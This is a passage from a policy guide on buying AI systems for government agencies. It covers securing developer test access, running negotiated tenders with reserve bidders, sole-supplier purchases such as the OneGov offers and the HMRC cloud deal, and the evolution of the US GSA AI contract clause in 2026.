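An integrator controls its own prompts and logs, but it usually doesn't have the model's internals or a version without safeguards. If it promises access to them anyway, the agency can claim damages for breach but still can't run the tests that require them. The same problem limits any assessment right that binds only the contractor, including the government's right in the US General Services Administration's 2026 clause.

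The agency should ask bidders to attach a signed letter from the developer covering anything that only the developer can provide. The letter should list what the developer will provide, last as long as the contract and allow the agency to enforce it directly. A developer may prefer to give sensitive access to a government institute, which then reports the result to the agency. This is usually enough, provided the institute has agreed to do the work and is allowed to share its findings.

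A mandatory requirement of this kind can reduce competition more than it appears to. Suppose four integrators plan to bid and three use the same developer's model. If that developer refuses to sign, the agency has one bidder left. The agency should approach the developers as well as the integrators before publishing the tender. If a developer refuses, the agency can ask bidders to show that their product also works with another model, or it can accept less access and give the system fewer powers.

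### Should purchases depend on an institute's test?

A government could solve part of this problem for all its agencies by buying only models that its institute has tested. One test for dangerous capabilities would then serve every buyer, including small agencies with no testers of their own. Developers would also have a commercial reason to keep giving the institute access, which they can now withdraw without losing a sale.

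The most immediate objection is that the American centre may lack the capacity to do this testing. If its 40 or so evaluations all came after its first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two a month. Five developers that each released one new version a month would need five evaluations a month. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its regular assessments by August 2026, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The government could approve more testers. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would use federally funded research centres, partly to avoid having one body both set the standard and check compliance.

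Testing also causes delay. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that under the order the wait for general release can exceed 30 days, because trusted partners usually get a period with the model after the government does. If agencies had to wait for a test of every update, they would keep using versions with known security flaws. Letting agencies install urgent repairs first and test them afterwards would help, but suppliers would try to describe ordinary updates as urgent repairs.

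Developers may be less candid with testers if a bad result could shut them out of government sales. They now give testers unreleased models and switch off the safeguards, and a bad result has few consequences for them. With sales at stake, they would have reason to hand over only finished models, answer questions through lawyers and dispute every finding. This concern seems plausible, though no study appears to have measured the effect for AI. However, the prospect of publication already gives developers some reason for caution, and Anthropic has still let METR publish without its approval.

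Political control is another risk. Staff at the American centre are said to have begun reporting informally to the White House. If every federal purchase depended on the centre's verdict, officials could use it to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. For systems that can reach sensitive networks or act without approval, an agency could require a completed institute test but no particular score. The institute would certify which version it tested, when, and with what access, and would tell the agency in confidence about any serious problem the developer had not fixed. The developer would lose sales if it refused the test, whereas a bad result would first lead to a repair or tighter limits on the system. The developer would still have some reason to hide the worst findings. Buyers might also mistake a completed test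 for approval, so the certificate should state what the institute did not test.

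## Running the competition from shortlist to signature

A safety term in the tender can still be missing from the signed contract. Officials may trade it away in the last weeks of negotiation, or put off settling its details until the losing bidders have left the competition. The agency can prevent this by keeping a second company in the running until the first has committed to the term.

Suppose the benefits agency is British and also wants an assistant that tells claimants which benefits they can get. It expects to pay about £6 million over three years. All figures for this purchase are invented.

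### Keeping a rival until the terms are settled

The agency should publish the whole contract with the tender, including the annexes on testing. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 crosswalk* sets out how American rules encourage agencies to circulate a draft request for proposals even earlier. Drafting the contract early might take lawyers and technical staff six weeks, and that work is wasted if the agency cancels the purchase. Early drafting isn't worthwhile for a £20,000 subscription that the supplier sells only on its standard terms.

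Edwards (2026), a former federal contracting official, argues in *Competitive Negotiation Under The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* that companies competing for complex American contracts very likely don't understand the requirement in any depth. Edwards thinks even the winner may not understand it until work begins. The agency should therefore go through the difficult clauses with each bidder before anyone names a price.

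Each bidder then answers every term by accepting it at no charge, accepting it at a stated price, or proposing other wording. Bidders may give only the first two answers to mandatory terms, and "noted" counts as a refusal. The agency should compare total prices with all the mandatory terms included. Otherwise, a bidder could put a high price on a term it expects the agency to drop and look cheap on the rest. This work takes time for both sides, so the agency can leave out terms that every likely supplier already offers.

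Bidders who expect to negotiate may raise their first prices to leave room for concessions. Edwards notes that American defence officials warned Congress of this before it made such negotiations mandatory in 1962. Agencies usually address the problem by reserving the right to negotiate without promising to do so. If the first offers settle everything important, the agency can accept the best one without another round.

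Testing the shortlisted systems before the award costs more. Suppose the winner expects a profit of £900,000, and each bidder must spend £250,000 on testing and a final offer. With three equally strong bidders, each can expect £300,000 on average, so taking part is just worthwhile. With four, each can expect only £225,000, which is less than it must spend, so a sensible company drops out. The agency could keep all four by paying each £50,000 towards its costs, or it could shortlist three. A clear favourite also discourages the other bidders, even when there are only a few.

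In 2025 two British ministries began buying an AI tool for planning decisions and gave shortlisted bidders two weeks to build and demonstrate prototypes. Two weeks is long enough to see whether a product works at all, but Charnock and colleagues consider even three weeks too short for outside evaluators to repeat a failed test. British buyers must assess demonstrations by the published criteria, according to *Competitive Tendering Procedures*, so a safety test that the criteria don't cover can't decide the award. For simple software that the agency can cancel at a month's notice, a trial after purchase may be enough.

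After the tests, the agency keeps two finalists until both have made final offers. Keeping the second might cost £120,000 in staff and legal time, equal to 2 per cent of the contract price. That is worth paying if a sole remaining bidder would charge over 2 per cent more or refuse a safety term the agency needs. A second finalist that has already failed the safety test isn't worth the expense, because the favourite will probably find out and stop competing.

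The runner-up can then serve as a reserve bidder whose final offer stays open until the winner signs. In the earlier example with three bidders, A won at £18 million because B would go no lower. If A asks for better terms before signing and B's offer is still open, the agency can switch to B at the same price with little delay. Without B's offer, the agency would have to run another competition, which B would win at £19 million, so A could ask for at least £1 million more.

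A reserve bidder that keeps its offer open may have to set staff aside, and it will charge for this if the period is long. The model it offered may also be withdrawn, so the agency should require the bidder to keep the tested version available or supply another that passes the same tests. British auditors found that reserve arrangements for private finance projects lost credibility after a few months, so four months is probably near the limit for holding a reserve. If the agency expects to sign within days, or could buy much the same product elsewhere, it doesn't need a reserve.

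Only small matters, such as names, delivery addresses and invoice formats, should remain for the preferred-supplier stage. The simplest way to ensure this is to have both finalists sign the same final contract as part of their offers, so that the agency need only countersign one. Its lawyers then have to finish two contracts instead of one, though they can leave open any details that neither side would pay to change.

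### What the law lets a buyer change

Directive 2014/24/EU, the European Union's main procurement law, provides two procedures that let public buyers hold talks with suppliers. Buyers may use them only on certain grounds, for example when suppliers have to adapt existing products or when the contract's complexity makes negotiation necessary. A contract for an assistant that has to follow one country's benefit rules would usually qualify.

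In the competitive procedure with negotiation, bidders submit first tenders and improve them in talks, and then the buyer sets a common deadline for final tenders. The buyer can't negotiate the minimum requirements or the award criteria. If the agency makes its limit on wrong advice a minimum requirement, neither a supplier nor a minister can negotiate a weaker limit. But if no supplier can meet it, the agency may have to start again.

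In a competitive dialogue, the buyer describes its needs and discusses possible solutions with shortlisted companies until it finds one or more that would work. It then asks for final tenders. This procedure suits an agency that hasn't decided whether claimants or its own phone staff should use the assistant. But because so much is undecided, companies can spend months discussing the product before anyone looks at the testing clause. The agency should include a draft contract in the discussions from the first meeting.

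These rules may change. Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Union's three main procurement directives with one regulation. The number of award procedures would fall from five to three, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026) describes a July draft in which an "open-negotiated procedure" becomes the standard route. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* describes another new procedure, in which a buyer sets out a problem, then tests and validates solutions before buying one. That procedure would suit AI well. The European Parliament and the Council must still negotiate the text, according to *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement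 rules*, so anyone planning a purchase for early 2027 should work from the existing directive.

Britain's competitive flexible procedure gives buyers more freedom to design the talks. The law doesn't fix the number of bidders, though official guidance recommends at least three for procedures with extensive negotiation. The agency can change the weights of its award criteria within a published range until it invites final bids. It should also list which elements are open to negotiation. If the list omits the right to test, the agency gets some of the protection that European buyers get from their directive.

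*The Competitive Flexible Procedure and Negotiation* (2026), a discussion paper by Britain's Government Commercial Function, says buyers can still negotiate after naming a preferred supplier, for example to improve its final tender. The paper is not policy or legal advice, and the official guidance allows only limited negotiation at that stage. A buyer may get a slightly better price this way but shouldn't count on adding a safety term to the contract.

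US officials have been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases, since 2025. Nearly all agencies have adopted interim versions of the new text, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The formal proposal for Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, appeared on 18 September 2026 and gave no date for the final rule.

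The old rules called talks with competing bidders "discussions". Officials often kept them short because losing bidders could use them as grounds for a protest, and some just read out a list of weaknesses and took written questions. Edwards counts at least 2,371 protest decisions about discussions by the Government Accountability Office, which rules on many such complaints. In a briefing that Edwards quotes, the staff who rewrote the rules said they wanted "actual bargaining", including over licensing and intellectual property.

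According to the official guide *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15*, the contracting officer picks the proposals "best suited for further negotiation" (the competitive range) and must negotiate with every responsible bidder in it. The officer must tell each bidder about any serious weakness in its proposal, but may hold further talks with one bidder without doing so with the others. Once talks end, the remaining bidders get equal time to submit a final revision. After that, the officer can ask for clarifications that don't change the price or other material terms.

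Edwards doubts that the new wording requires officers to exchange offers and counteroffers, and expects the bodies that hear protests to settle the question. The freedom to hold extra talks with one bidder would help an officer who needs to fix a single company's testing arrangements, but it could also help her coach a favourite. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* suggests that this freedom may weaken complaints about unequal treatment. NASA's supplement to the earlier rules had a useful safeguard that barred officers from relaxing a requirement for one bidder unless the others could bid on the relaxed version too.

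The proposed rule would also narrow "deficiency" to mean a failure to meet a material term of the tender, according to The National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). Staff who worked on the rewrite said in their briefing that a company has no deficiency if it describes a plan and later changes it. A bidder's description of how it would support safety testing may therefore not bind it. The agency should write the support it needs into the contract and identify that support as a material term.

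| Procedure | What may change | Until when | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competitive procedure with negotiation | Bids, prices and contract terms | The deadline for final tenders | Minimum requirements and award criteria |
| EU competitive dialogue | The solution and most of the terms | The buyer closes the dialogue; afterwards bidders may only clarify and refine | The basic needs in the notice, and the award criteria |
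| UK competitive flexible procedure | Bids, the terms listed for negotiation, and details of the criteria | Final bids, with limited changes at the preferred-supplier stage | The announced process; the buyer can't add award criteria |
| US negotiated procurement | Price, schedule, technical offer and contract terms | The final proposal revision | Evaluation factors, unless the agency amends the tender for all bidders |

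### The assistant's calendar

The minister wants the assistant to be ready on 4 October 2027, when a new disability benefit opens. The agency works back from that date.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The agency circulates a draft contract and asks which terms would stop companies from bidding |
| 8 February | It publishes the tender notice, specification, full contract and test method |
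| 8 March | Companies' requests to take part are due |
| 22 March | The agency invites three companies to make first offers |
| 26 April | First offers are due, with an answer to every term |
| 4 May to 1 June | The agency tests all three systems over 20 working days |
| 2 to 18 June | Bidders fix faults, and each may take one retest |
| 21 June | The agency keeps two finalists and opens talks on the listed terms |
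| 5 July | It closes the talks and issues the final contract to both |
| 2 August | Signed final offers are due, open until 30 November |
| 24 August | After sending both finalists their assessments, the agency publishes the award notice |
| 6 September | The agency signs, after the required eight working days |
| 7 September to 1 October | Phone staff run the acceptance test |
| 4 October | Planned launch |

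Two of the bidders use the same developer's model. On 18 May, halfway through testing, that developer announces that it will withdraw the tested version in September. Both bidders want to switch to its replacement. Testing the new version takes another three weeks, which moves the launch to about 25 October, although the new benefit will still open on 4 October.

One official suggests that the agency name the bidder with the best results as the preferred supplier on 21 June, skip the final offers, and settle the remaining terms, including the yearly charge for retesting, over the summer. In theory, this would more than make up for the three lost weeks. But the agency would be negotiating those terms with a company that had no rival and knew the launch date.

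Suppose each week of delay costs £80,000 in extra phone staff, or £240,000 over three weeks. If the company used its position to raise the yearly charge for retesting by £80,000, the increase would cancel the whole saving over three years. The agency would also have left unsettled its right to notice of model changes, which it has just learned it needs. And its tender notice promised two finalists a chance to make final offers, so the rejected finalist would have good grounds for a challenge.

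The agency would do better to hire temporary phone staff for October and keep both finalists. It could also shorten the talks if the first offers had left few terms open. The mistake was scheduling an eight-month purchase with no spare weeks when developers change the product every few months. Three spare weeks before the launch would have removed most of the pressure to choose early.

### Signs of trouble before signature

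If a late draft still says "to be agreed", the agency will usually have to negotiate that term without competition. It can search the draft for those words, and for empty annexes, before it invites final offers. A bidder that answers several terms with "happy to discuss" is an earlier sign of the same problem. If the agency can't finish a clause in time, it should write in a default, such as its own test method, that applies unless both sides agree on another.

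Sometimes the supplier's terms gradually replace the agency's, starting when a bidder returns a new document instead of marking up the agency's contract, or includes a link to its online terms. Those terms may restrict the uses the agency is buying the product for, and the supplier may be able to change them later. The agency should attach a dated copy of any terms it accepts and state that its own contract prevails where the two conflict. For a cheap standard product, the agency may have to accept the supplier's terms or do without.

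If the government announces a launch date before the contract is signed, the supplier can see how much a delay would embarrass the buyer. Often the first sign of such an announcement is a request from the press office for a date to put in a speech. Officials can offer a season instead, or say that the service will open once it has passed its tests. If the minister has already announced a date, the agency should make sure that its reserve offer stays valid well past that date.

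A finalist that is about to withdraw often stops asking questions, sends junior staff to meetings or asks for a second extension. The agency should ask what is wrong, since the cause may be a single clause or the cost of testing, which the agency could help pay. It can also keep the third company's first offer open until both final offers have arrived, if the tender notice allows it to bring that company back. If a finalist is merely late, American contracting officers may soon be able to accept its proposal. According to *You Said, We Did*, a page on the FAR rewrite, the proposed rule would allow this if it serves the government's interest and doesn't unduly delay the award.

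Before bringing a challenge, a losing bidder may ask for scoring records or complain in writing that a rival had more help during the tests. The agency should answer these complaints while it can still correct the problem, for example by giving every bidder the same extra day with the test files. It should also keep notes of each meeting. In Britain, if a bidder starts a court claim and notifies the agency before the eight working days are up, the agency normally cannot sign until the court decides otherwise. The case could outlast the finalists' offers, so as soon as the claim arrives, the agency should ask both companies to extend them.

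## Buying AI without a competition

The second finalist, the reserve offer and the common deadline all require at least two companies that want the contract. Many AI purchases attract only one, and sometimes staff are using the product before anyone has written a requirement. A team leader at the benefits agency might accept a free trial of a tool that summarises claimants' phone calls. Six months later, 600 caseworkers rely on the summaries, and the official who writes the specification describes the tool they already use.

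A supplier can get into that position by several routes, most of them lawful and ordinary.

| Route | How the supplier gets in | What makes it hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Direct award | The buyer picks one company because the purchase is small or urgent, or because nobody else seems able to do the work | The buyer has no rival offer to compare, and the same reasons may justify the next award |
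| Order under an old framework agreement | The buyer orders AI from a company that won its place before the buyer wanted any | The buyer's data is often with that company already, and the framework may have no AI terms |
| Free or nearly free offer | Staff can start at once, because nobody needs a budget | Staff build their routines around the product before the price rises |
| Unpaid pilot | The company builds a working version at its own expense | Only that company understands what it built |
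| Memorandum of understanding | A minister and a company announce that they will work together | Officials hear one company's ideas first, and ending a public partnership is embarrassing |
| New feature in existing software | The supplier adds AI to a product the buyer already uses | Removing the feature may mean replacing the whole product |

British government departments commonly get frontier models through procurement frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not been on the main frameworks themselves, so departments have bought access from cloud companies on G-Cloud. This framework has more than 4,000 suppliers and allows some orders without a further competition.

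### What the British figures count

Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reported in November that British public bodies had signed more than 280 AI deals, worth over £500 million in total, without any competitive process since Labour took office in 2024. They signed another 42 after only limited competition. The group, which campaigns and brings legal cases, used data from Sell to State, a procurement intelligence firm.

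The data covers only contracts whose descriptions contain words such as "AI", "LLM" or "ChatGPT". It leaves out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers, so it misses most of the framework route. It also misses a £240 million Ministry of Defence award to Palantir, an American data company. A keyword search can also include spending on things other than AI. The largest contract in the data is a Cabinet Office deal with KPMG and Ernst & Young to train civil servants in leadership and management as well as AI.

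About 60 per cent of the contracts were too small for the law to require a tender. The £5.2 million threshold that Good Law Project complains about applies to defence and security construction, not software. The lowest threshold for bodies such as local councils is £207,720. If that limit applied to all the small contracts, they would total at most about £40 million, and most of the money would have gone through larger ones. The larger contracts include a £12 million Ministry of Defence deal with the startup Adarga for a military AI platform.

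Duncan McCann, who leads the group's work on technology, thinks ministers have fallen for the industry's hype and are putting public money and privacy at risk. The Cabinet Office did not explain to the group why so many contracts had no competition. A department can demand safety terms even from a single supplier, but the figures don't show how many of the buyers obtained them.

### The British memoranda

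Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed memoranda of understanding (statements of shared intentions) with several AI companies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues Anthropic's joint research with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and security risks. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

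DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is firmer. It lasts 36 months and provides for the institute to get "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement covering shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

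All three memoranda are voluntary and have no legal force. If Google DeepMind withdrew the priority access, DSIT could not sue. None of the memoranda gives a department the right to test a product it buys.

The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each address future purchases in only one rather unclear sentence, which appears to mean that they don't affect procurement decisions. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms the company in any competition, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest. However, the company may lend engineers to departments, and it plans to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google Cloud. A company has an advantage if its engineers have worked beside the officials who later write a specification, and statements like these in a memorandum can't remove that advantage.

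DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on its memorandum, but DSIT had invited AI companies to apply for the pilot, so Anthropic did not get the work simply because it had signed. The 12-month pilot contract was unpaid, and DSIT planned a paid national procurement in 2026–27 only if the technology worked.

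In March 2026 an MP asked whether the three companies had agreed to specific, measurable deliverables. The minister's reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) mentions the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice, but no targets. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before release after working with the institute, which is perhaps the best argument for this kind of cooperation. The government got that benefit without buying anything.

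Onwurah, the science committee's chair, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked what public data the company would see, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. DSIT replied that OpenAI gets no access to government datasets and that any purchase would follow the usual process. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, expects projects guided by OpenAI to favour startups that build on its technology. When another MP asked about reliance on a few American companies, Narayan answered that existing competition and procurement rules apply to the partnerships. Those rules govern how a department awards a contract but have much less effect on which suppliers' products officials get used to beforehand.

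### America's one-dollar offers

OpenAI and Anthropic made their one-dollar offers in August 2025 as part of OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, negotiates offers for all agencies. Google charged 47 cents. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, a GSA official said agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people.

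GSA wanted agencies to be able to try the technology before "a lengthy acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. GSA puts the savings from its AI offers at about $1.4 billion. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) points out that GSA calculated the figure against list prices and that nobody has audited it. Agencies might never have bought so many licences at those prices.

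OpenAI's one-dollar offer ended on 30 September 2026. Until the end of 2028, agencies pay half the standard price for what they use, and OpenAI waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users who each use $20 worth of ChatGPT a month at standard prices. It paid $1 for the first year and will now pay $1.2 million a year. If the discount and the waiver both end in December 2028, the same use will cost $4.2 million a year.

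GSA never hid this, and one of its officials said in August that prices would "eventually increase". The new offer has no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency can stop using the product without paying a penalty. But it would have to take the product away from staff who have used it for a year.

GSA's AI terms and conditions apply to the new offer and help protect government data, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*. The rest of GSA's announcement is mostly about price and access. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's pages, adds that OpenAI must report on usage and savings and that there is a checkpoint after one year. GSA could ask for better testing terms at that point, since the discount would still have more than a year left and OpenAI would presumably want agencies to keep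 using its models.

Other agencies had less time to plan. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported that Google's and Anthropic's offers were also due to expire at the end of September. Token Runner, a site built with Anthropic's Claude, lists extended end dates of 31 October for Anthropic and 15 November for Google. An agency can't run a competition in the extra four to six weeks, so it has to accept the next offer or go without.

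### A tender with one bidder

Publishing a tender doesn't guarantee a competition either. In June 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, invited bids to move its systems out of three old data centres and host them for seven to ten years. HMRC planned to shortlist up to three companies and negotiate with them before final tenders, according to its notice, *Procurement for the provision of Hyperscaler Services to enable Data Centre Exit* (2025). The planned process looks much like the one the benefits agency designed for its assistant.

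But HMRC would consider only a "hyperscaler", one of the largest cloud companies. It had also skipped full market testing because of "tight timescales". Instead, it sent questions to five companies and talked to each for two hours.

Oracle and Microsoft soon left the process. HMRC provisionally shortlisted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and IBM, but IBM and Google also withdrew, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS emerges as ‘sole bidder’ for HMRC’s £500m datacentre migration project*. AWS submitted the only tender and won in March 2026. The contract is worth £472.8 million including VAT, The Register's *HMRC hands £473M Fujitsu migration deal to AWS after competition melts away* reports.

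Anonymous sources told reporters that the tender favoured AWS. HMRC had rejected a hybrid design, which would have kept some systems outside the public cloud, and one insider thought only AWS or Microsoft had the track record HMRC wanted. Another said the government had "zero power" to negotiate. These sources may have worked for the companies that dropped out. HMRC maintains that it followed the rules and got value for money. The Register quotes HMRC's boss as saying it got 50 per cent off, but there was no second bid to judge that price against.

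HMRC could hardly have started again once its bidders had gone. It planned to award the contract in April 2026 and has to leave the data centres by June 2028. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the move should take up to two years, which left about two months to spare.

HMRC had depended on a supplier before. In June 2025 it gave Fujitsu, which runs the old data centres, a further £280 million without a tender to keep applications working until 2028, according to The Stack's *Hyperscaler, help! HMRC waves £500 million at the cloud for painful migration*. HMRC's legal ground for one such contract was "absence of competition for technical reasons".

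The AWS deal is a hosting contract, and there is no public evidence that HMRC gave up a safety term to get it. But cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so a department that keeps its records with one of them has a strong reason to use that company's models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) calls the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology providers.

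### When one supplier is a reasonable choice

Critics of these routes tend to underrate how slow a competition is. A British competition run from scratch typically takes at least 24 weeks from notice to award, and a developer may replace its model in that time. An order under a framework takes two to 12 weeks. A competition can also cost more than the product when the product is a cheap subscription.

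Buyers also learn from using a system. After a month with the call-summary tool, the benefits agency might find that it handles strong accents well but leaves out dates that claimants mention. An official who had only seen demonstrations would probably not have thought to set a limit on missing dates.

A government can pay for this kind of learning instead of accepting it as a gift. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two awards in a £180 million programme for small British companies. The companies develop technology for a particular public problem, test it in real settings and keep the intellectual property.

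Sometimes only one company can do the work, for example because no other model has clearance for a classified network. Officials should check that this is true, since the claim often comes from the incumbent. Under the Procurement Act, British buyers generally have to publish a notice before a direct award, which gives other companies a chance to object. More companies will respond if the notice describes the problem to be solved rather than the incumbent's product.

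### Protections that work without a rival

A buyer with no rival supplier can still refuse to buy. That threat is strongest before staff have started using the product, which is also when a company offering a free trial most wants the agency to accept. The benefits agency should therefore write a short set of minimum terms and start no trial until the company has signed them:

- The agency may test the system, read its logs and share the results with other public bodies.
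- The company gives notice before it changes the model.
- The company doesn't train models on the agency's data, and deletes the data when the trial ends.
- Access stops on a fixed date unless a senior official extends it in writing.
- Neither side owes the other a later contract.

If the company refuses, the agency has lost only a trial.

Limiting the number of users keeps the cost of switching low. Suppose it would cost £500 per user to retrain staff and move records to another call-summary tool. With 50 users, leaving would cost £25,000, and the agency could easily turn down a bad offer. Leaving would cost £300,000 with the 600 who ended up using it, which would give the supplier much more room to raise its price. Limiting the duration helps for the same reason. Three months is probably enough for a tool like this, though too short to see how a system handles a yearly rush of claims.

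If the supplier charges by use, the agency also needs a spending limit, because staff who find a tool helpful will use it more. The agency should set the limit in the supplier's system, with a warning at 80 per cent, so that it knows about high spending before the invoice arrives. A limit that cuts off the service is suitable only during a trial. Once claimants depend on the service, losing it in the last week of the month may do more harm than the overspend.

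The agency should also keep sensitive data out of early trials by using invented calls or old ones with personal details removed, although this will make the results less realistic. If the tool does well, the agency can run it on live calls inside its own network after a security review. Caseworkers would continue to write their own notes, so the agency could compare them with the tool's notes without anyone relying on the tool.

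For software it already owns, the agency needs a contract term that requires the supplier to deliver new AI features switched off. Turning one on should require the same approval as buying a new product. If the current contract has no such term, the agency may still be able to block the feature in the software's settings until renewal.

The hardest rule to keep is that an agency must hold a competition before a pilot becomes a service. Calling something a pilot does not exempt it from British procurement law, but officials can keep calling it one for years. The agency should decide at the start what will end the pilot, such as the first payment, a 51st user or the first real claimant. If it expects a competition to take 24 weeks, it has to publish the tender about halfway through a 12-month pilot. Otherwise it will have to choose between withdrawing a useful tool and extending the contract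 without competition, much as HMRC did with Fujitsu.

The company that ran the pilot will know far more than other bidders about the agency's records and staff. To reduce that advantage, the agency can give every bidder the pilot's results, the list of faults and a description of the connections to its systems. The minimum terms have to allow this, or the company may claim that the results are confidential.

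The British government also uses a form of unpaid pilot in which several companies build prototypes at the same time, usually for 12 months or more, with no promise of paid work. Officials can compare the products and ask each company for the same test access while it still hopes to win the later contract. But few small companies can afford to work unpaid for a year, and the large ones presumably expect to recover the cost afterwards. For the call-summary tool, the agency could instead pay three companies £30,000 each for an eight-week trial.

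Some purchases will still come down to one supplier. The agency can then ask for an independent cost estimate and access to the supplier's cost records, as the hospital trusts at Roehampton did, and it can keep the contract short. When all but one bidder drops out of a tender, as happened to HMRC, the agency should ask each company that left which requirement made it leave before negotiating with the remaining bidder. If the agency has allowed three spare months, it can correct the requirement and publish the tender again.

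## Standard terms for every supplier: the US General Services Administration's clause of 2026

An agency with only one possible supplier doesn't always have to negotiate every safety term itself. If a central purchasing body has already put a right to test into every supplier's standing contract, the agency can use that right. In 2026 GSA tried to provide such terms, in clause 552.239-7001, for AI that agencies buy through its contracts.

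### Why suppliers resist together

Unlike a supplier an agency has already chosen, a bidder that refuses a standard clause loses the work to a rival that accepts it. The clause also raises every rival's costs, so the winner can usually raise its price to cover its own. In the three-bidder example, A's profit stayed at £1 million when the testing clause cost every supplier the same.

While the clause is still a draft, companies can object to it together and without risking an order. An agency that dislikes one bidder's terms can choose another bidder, but GSA has no alternative if every supplier objects to the same sentence. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade group, commented on both drafts. Its members account for "a significant percentage" of sales through GSA contracts, according to its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

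Companies have the most reason to oppose terms that cost them more than they cost their rivals, because such terms can lose them the contract. They also have reason to oppose terms whose cost they can't estimate, such as unlimited liability, and terms that other customers might copy. GSA's first draft contained all three kinds.

### Two drafts and a final text

GSA published that draft on 6 March 2026, as part of a planned update to its Multiple Award Schedule. The Schedule is a large framework agreement from which federal agencies, and some state and local governments, order products at negotiated prices. Suppliers had until 20 March to comment. On 19 March GSA extended the deadline to 3 April at their request and removed the clause from the update, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026). The next update, on 4 June, also omitted the clause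 (Federal Schedules, *GSA MAS Refresh 32*, 2026).

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. It received more than 75 comments and issued the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Text of 28 September |
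|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a large language model (LLM) processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Licence for "any lawful" government purpose | Yes | Narrower licence | No return to the March wording reported |
| Ban on refusals based on supplier policy | Yes | No ban reported | No ban reported |
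| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for models from US companies | Preference for US systems, with exceptions for some open models |
| Government assessments | At any time, with its own tests | Kept | Kept |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | No change reported | Within seven days, for material changes |
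| Supplier's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |
| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, but not over law or mandatory clauses |

GSA also changed the title from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The clause's coverage changed too. An LLM that reads benefit claims would probably fall under the final clause, but older statistical software that scores claimants for fraud risk would not, although a wrong score could do a claimant just as much harm.

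### Who asked for the changes

GSA (2026) told suppliers in March that it would consider their comments but not respond formally. The link between a company's request and a change to the clause is therefore mostly inferred from what companies asked for and what GSA did next.

The ban on foreign components was one of the main complaints. Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the ban extended to open-source data and research, and that industry also criticised the clause's broad scope and unlimited licence. By June GSA had replaced the ban with a preference for models from American companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft also limited decommissioning costs, protected trade secrets, and gave suppliers written notice and a chance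 to fix a fault before termination for cause.

The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed several of these changes. In August PSC (2026) also asked for a clearer scope, narrower government ownership of data and intellectual property, a phased introduction, and relief for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but whose training data and code are not public. GSA narrowed the scope and gave suppliers' existing technology more protection. It did not phase in the clause, and gave suppliers three weeks between the final text and the effective date.

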